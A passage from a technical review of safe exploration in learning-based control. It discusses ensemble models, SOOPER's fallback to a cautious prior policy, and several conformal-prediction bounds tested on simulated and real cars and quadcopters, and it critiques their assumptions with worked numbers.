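The car had to reach a goal behind a barrier of tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy it lost in collisions, and the budget of 15 allowed light contact. The researchers first collected the 25,000 transitions with a safe but slow policy, then let the algorithm learn on the car for 75 episodes, and repeated this three times. The average cost stayed within the budget throughout, and the reward rose above the first policy's. A version that used only the average of the five cost predictions had higher costs.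 The published curves are averages over the three repetitions, so individual episodes may have exceeded 15.

They also ran the ensemble version on five simulated tasks, 25 times each, and report that it stayed safe in every episode. A standard learning algorithm with the same networks but no allowance for uncertainty exceeded the budget on some tasks. On the cart-and-pole task, five networks were enough, and larger ensembles stayed further below the budget but earned slightly less reward.

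### A cautious policy to fall back on

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, takes an approach closer to SafeMPC's backup controller. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a prior policy that is safe but performs poorly. Engineers can train this policy in a simulator with deliberately varied physics or from recorded data.

At each step, a second, exploratory policy proposes an action. SOOPER adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the machine took this action and then switched permanently to the prior policy. If the sum is below the budget, the machine takes the action. Otherwise the prior policy takes over.

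Suppose the budget is 10 and, ignoring discounting, the machine has already used 4. The model predicts a further cost of 3, and the allowance for model error is 2. The total is 9, which is within the budget. One step later, the cost so far is 5, the predicted further cost is 3.5 and the allowance is still 2. The total is now 10.5, so the prior policy takes over.

The allowance is a multiple λ of the model's uncertainty, added up along the predicted path. This avoids a search for the worst dynamics function in the model set, but the λ given by the theorem is very large. With a discount factor of 0.99, seven state components, β = 3, costs of at most 1 and noise of 0.1, λ is about 10,800, so an uncertainty of 0.001 at a single step would add about 11 to the estimated cost. Of the values tried on a simulated cart and pole, higher ones kept the cost below the budget more reliably and reduced the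 reward only slightly.

The exploring policy learns from simulated episodes that end as soon as the prior policy would take over. At that point it receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the prior policy would still earn. This encourages it to find actions that do not trigger the takeover. A planner that does not account for its safety filter may keep proposing the same forbidden action, as in the SafeMPC paper's integer example. When Wendl and colleagues removed the early endings, costs stayed high on two tasks. With the early endings, SOOPER needed the prior policy less and less.

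The safety theorem assumes joint coverage over all states, inputs and episodes. It also assumes that, from any state, the prior policy's expected cost is no higher than the best safe policy's. The second assumption is strong, because exploration may take the machine to states for which nobody designed or tested the prior policy.

The SOOPER experiments, like those of Vignola and colleagues, used an ensemble in place of the GP. On five simulated tasks where the true dynamics differed from those used to train the prior policy, SOOPER's average cost stayed within the budget throughout learning. It earned at least as much reward as any other method that met the budget on the same task. The comparison included SAILR, an earlier algorithm that also switches to a backup policy, and two standard methods that do not guarantee safety during learning. Each cost was an average over 128 trajectories,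 and the paper plots the highest of these averages but does not count the trajectories that exceeded the budget.

On the real race car, SOOPER started with a policy from a simple simulator and roughly doubled its reward in five repetitions, while the measured cost stayed within the budget. In simulation, it stayed safe when the researchers disturbed every action by up to 0.25 on a scale from −1 to 1, although the theory assumes Gaussian noise added to the state.

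Neither paper reports how often the ensemble's range contained the true next state. Wendl and colleagues write that the ensemble gave reliable uncertainty estimates, but they support this with rewards and costs. Those results show that the whole system worked on the tasks tested, not that the model covered the dynamics, because a cautious prior policy or a generous budget can keep a machine safe even when the model is wrong. An easy first check would have been to count how many transitions held out of training fall inside the range.

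### Setting the bound from held-out errors

Conformal prediction uses held-out transitions to set the bound itself. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common form, split conformal prediction. The engineer trains the model on one part of the data, calculates its error on each transition in the other part, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. For n errors and a permitted miss rate α, the bound is the error with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 errors and α = 0.05, the rank is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error.

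The next transition adds a hundredth error. If the 100 errors are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have occurred is equally likely, then the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. Its rank is therefore at most 95 with probability 95%, and in that case the new error is no larger than the 95th smallest of the other 99.

The argument works for any model and requires no kernel, norm bound or Lipschitz constant. Less accurate networks get wider bounds. There must be enough data for the chosen α. If the number of errors, n, is below 19, the rank required for 95% coverage exceeds n and the bound is infinite.

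### An average over data, states and steps

This guarantee is much weaker than a joint GP bound, partly because the 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 errors the engineer might have collected. Coverage varies from set to set, and about one set in 40 gives a bound that covers less than 90% of new transitions.

The guarantee also averages over states. Suppose a car spends 97% of its time on straights, where the model is accurate, and 3% in bends, where the errors are much larger. The 95th smallest error will usually come from a straight. The bound can then cover about 95% of all transitions, as guaranteed, but fail in every bend.

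Finally, the 95% applies to one prediction at a time. To cover 1,000 steps together with 99% probability, the engineer can allow each step a 0.001% chance of exceeding its bound. This requires at least 99,999 held-out errors, and with exactly that many, the bound is the largest of them. Ma and colleagues call this approach overly conservative and instead use a method by Cleaveland and co-authors that calibrates on whole trajectories. In the simplest version, the engineer records the largest error in each of 99 trajectories and uses the 95th smallest of these as the bound. The bound then holds throughout the next trajectory with 95% probability, if that trajectory is exchangeable with the others.

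A controller easily breaks exchangeability. If the engineer collects the held-out errors at up to 1 m/s and the controller then drives at 2 m/s, the new errors will tend to be larger, and the engineer cannot tell from the old ones by how much. Successive states of a machine also depend on each other, so one large error often follows another. The planner, which picks its inputs after the bound is known, may also favour states where the bound is too small. Exploration makes these problems worse because its purpose is to reach states unlike those in the data.

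### Reweighting the errors for a car and a quadcopter

*Safety Beyond the Training Data* (Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou, 2026) gives more weight to held-out errors near the planned state and input. An error at distance r gets weight ρ^r, with ρ slightly below 1. The unknown new error is treated as infinite and gets weight 1. The bound is the smallest value such that errors no larger than it make up at least 1 − α of the total weight.

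Suppose the required coverage is 90%, 950 held-out errors of at most 0.1 come from points 10 units away, and 50 errors between 0.2 and 0.3 come from points one unit away.

| Weighting | Share of the distant, small errors | Resulting bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | at most 0.1 |
| ρ = 0.97 | 93% | at most 0.1 |
| ρ = 0.8 | 71% | between 0.2 and 0.3 |

The choice of ρ determines whether the planner detects that the model is less accurate nearby. Srinivasan and colleagues used 0.97 for the car and 0.8 for the quadcopter.

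A second network predicts a covariance matrix for the model's error, so the bound becomes an ellipsoid that can be longer in some directions than others. According to the printed formulas, this network affects only the ellipsoid's shape. If it doubled all its predicted errors at a point, the calibrated scaling factor would halve and the ellipsoid would stay the same. Predicting large errors in an unfamiliar region therefore does not, by itself, widen the bound there.

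The theorem for reweighted errors guarantees coverage of 1 − α minus a gap, which depends on how much the distribution of errors changes between the held-out points and the planned one. Limiting the gap requires assuming that this change is at most ε per unit of distance. The constant ε serves the same purpose as a Lipschitz constant and is just as hard to know. With ε = 0.01 and a weighted average distance of 5, the gap at the planned point is 0.1. Over a 15-step plan the gaps add up to 1.5, so the lower bound on the probability of coverage is negative and guarantees nothing. The theorem also assumes that the held-out data are independent of the states the machine visits, but the planner uses bounds from those data to choose where to go.

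The planner is a form of robust MPC called system level synthesis, in which the optimizer chooses the nominal plan and the feedback together. In tube MPC, the engineer usually fixes the feedback rule in advance. The optimizer can shrink the tube by correcting more strongly where that helps most, or by planning through regions with smaller error bounds. After each step, the controller adds the latest prediction error to the held-out set.

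With 15 steps per plan and α = 0.1/15 for each, a whole plan has a nominal coverage of 90%. But the controller replans after every step, and each new first step adds another 0.1/15 to the permitted risk. After 150 steps, this risk reaches 100%, so the guaranteed coverage for the run is zero even without any coverage gap. The plan also doesn't have to end in a safe set, so the method lacks the backup that SafeMPC relies on.

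### Errors outside the bound until the data catch up

All the tests were simulations. In the first, a car with four state components had to drive around an obstacle inside the region of the training data. The errors stayed within the bound on more than 99.33% of steps, as intended.

In the next test, the researchers removed the training data from a wide strip and changed the dynamics there so that the car drifted towards the obstacle. When the car entered the strip, the errors at first fell outside the ellipsoid. They moved back inside as the controller added new errors to the held-out set, and this happened sooner with 2,250 initial held-out points than with 4,250.

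More data made the response slower because the bound can leave out the largest 0.67% of errors, and that share contains more errors when the dataset is larger. If all errors had equal weight and every new one were larger than all the old ones, it would take 15 new errors to raise the bound above the old ones with 2,250 initial points, 28 with 4,250, and 67 with the 10,000 used in the other car tests. The weights are not far from equal at ρ = 0.97, since an error 10 units away still counts for 74% of one at the planned point. Until enough new errors accumulate, the car drives with a bound that does not cover the dynamics.

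The researchers then counted successful runs in three settings. They compared the ellipsoid with ordinary MPC, which has no safety margin, and with a conformal bound of the same size in every direction.

| Simulated task | Ordinary MPC | Same bound in all directions | Ellipsoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car inside the training region | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Car crossing a strip without data | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
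| Quadcopter near an obstacle, partly without data | 4 of 10 | no result | 8 of 10 |

The quadcopter had twelve state components, and an unmodelled force pulled it down in a 0.2 m thick shell around a spherical obstacle. The ellipsoidal method failed twice in this test, once because of a numerical problem rather than a collision. The improvement over ordinary MPC is encouraging, but ten runs per setting are too few to establish a failure rate. The researchers had made the quadcopter's ellipsoids less conservative by blending the predicted covariance with a fixed one, and they suggest that the tube may need to expand faster. Each planning step took 222 milliseconds on a laptop, while the model's time step was 50 milliseconds.

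Avoiding the region without data worked better than trying to bound the error in it. In a further test with the car, the researchers penalized distance from the held-out points. The car took a longer route, and the average prediction error fell by almost 90%.

### A bound that adapts during flight

Cherenson and Panagou (2026), in *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation*, give up exchangeability altogether. Their quadcopter's model is a neural network that keeps learning in flight, so that it can follow changes in the wind. Old errors are of little use for such a model, because they belong to earlier versions of it. The controller instead adjusts its bound q after every new error:

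- If the error exceeds q, it raises q by η(1 − α).
- If not, it lowers q by ηα.

With α = 0.1 and η = 0.1, a miss raises the bound by 0.09 and a success lowers it by 0.01. The bound stays level when there is one miss for every nine successes, so this feedback pushes the miss rate towards 10%. It works for any bounded sequence of errors, even one chosen by an adversary. Zhang, Park and Simeone had used the same principle to correct SafeOpt's multiplier.

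The quadcopter cannot measure the force error directly, since that would require its exact acceleration. The controller therefore compares the actual change in state over the last half second with the change the model predicted, and takes the largest discrepancy over any part of that interval. It can check each half-second forecast only when the interval is over. At 20 control steps per second, ten forecasts are always pending, so the controller keeps ten separate bounds and updates them in turn.

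Converting q into a bound on the error at each moment requires a limit L on how fast the error can change. For small q, the bound is √(2Lq). If L = 2 and q = 0.04, for example, the error can never exceed 0.4 during the half second, because a larger error could not rise and fall fast enough to keep the discrepancy that small. The simulated forces included random noise, which has no such limit. Cherenson and Panagou also assume that the robust MPC always finds a plan, whatever bound it receives.

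The controller provably keeps the quadcopter safe over at least 90% of the half-second windows on average in the long run, but this guarantee is very weak for a single flight. The general theory limits the difference between the actual and the intended coverage to (E + η)/(ηK) after K updates, where E is the largest possible error. With E = 1 and η = 0.1, this limit is 0.011 after 1,000 updates. Each of the ten bounds gets an update only every half second, so 1,000 updates take more than eight minutes. A five-second flight allows at most ten updates, for which the limit is 1.1, and this rules out nothing because two coverages can never differ by more than 1.

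Even with exactly 90% coverage, a flight of 100 steps has ten steps without a valid bound. These are likely to come in a row, because a gust that the network has not learned causes large errors until the network and the bound have adjusted. If the gust comes beside an obstacle, the quadcopter may crash during those ten steps, which last half a second, and the later steps with valid bounds that would have restored the average never happen. A joint GP guarantee with δ = 0.1 also permits failure, but with probability 90% the bound is valid at every step of every flight.

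The method worked well in a simulated flight, where a quadcopter had five seconds to pass through a narrow gap between two spheres and around a third, in wind that varied with time and place. The bound covered the true error 98.77% of the time, well above the 90% target, and the tube stayed narrow enough for the gap. A standard method that estimates the disturbance from recent motion covered the error only 50% of the time, and the quadcopter hit an obstacle. With the network's learning switched off, the bound still covered 94% of the errors, but it grew so wide that the planner did not route the quadcopter through the gap. The paper shows one flight for each case, so the results show that too small a bound can lead to a collision, but not how often the new method would prevent one.
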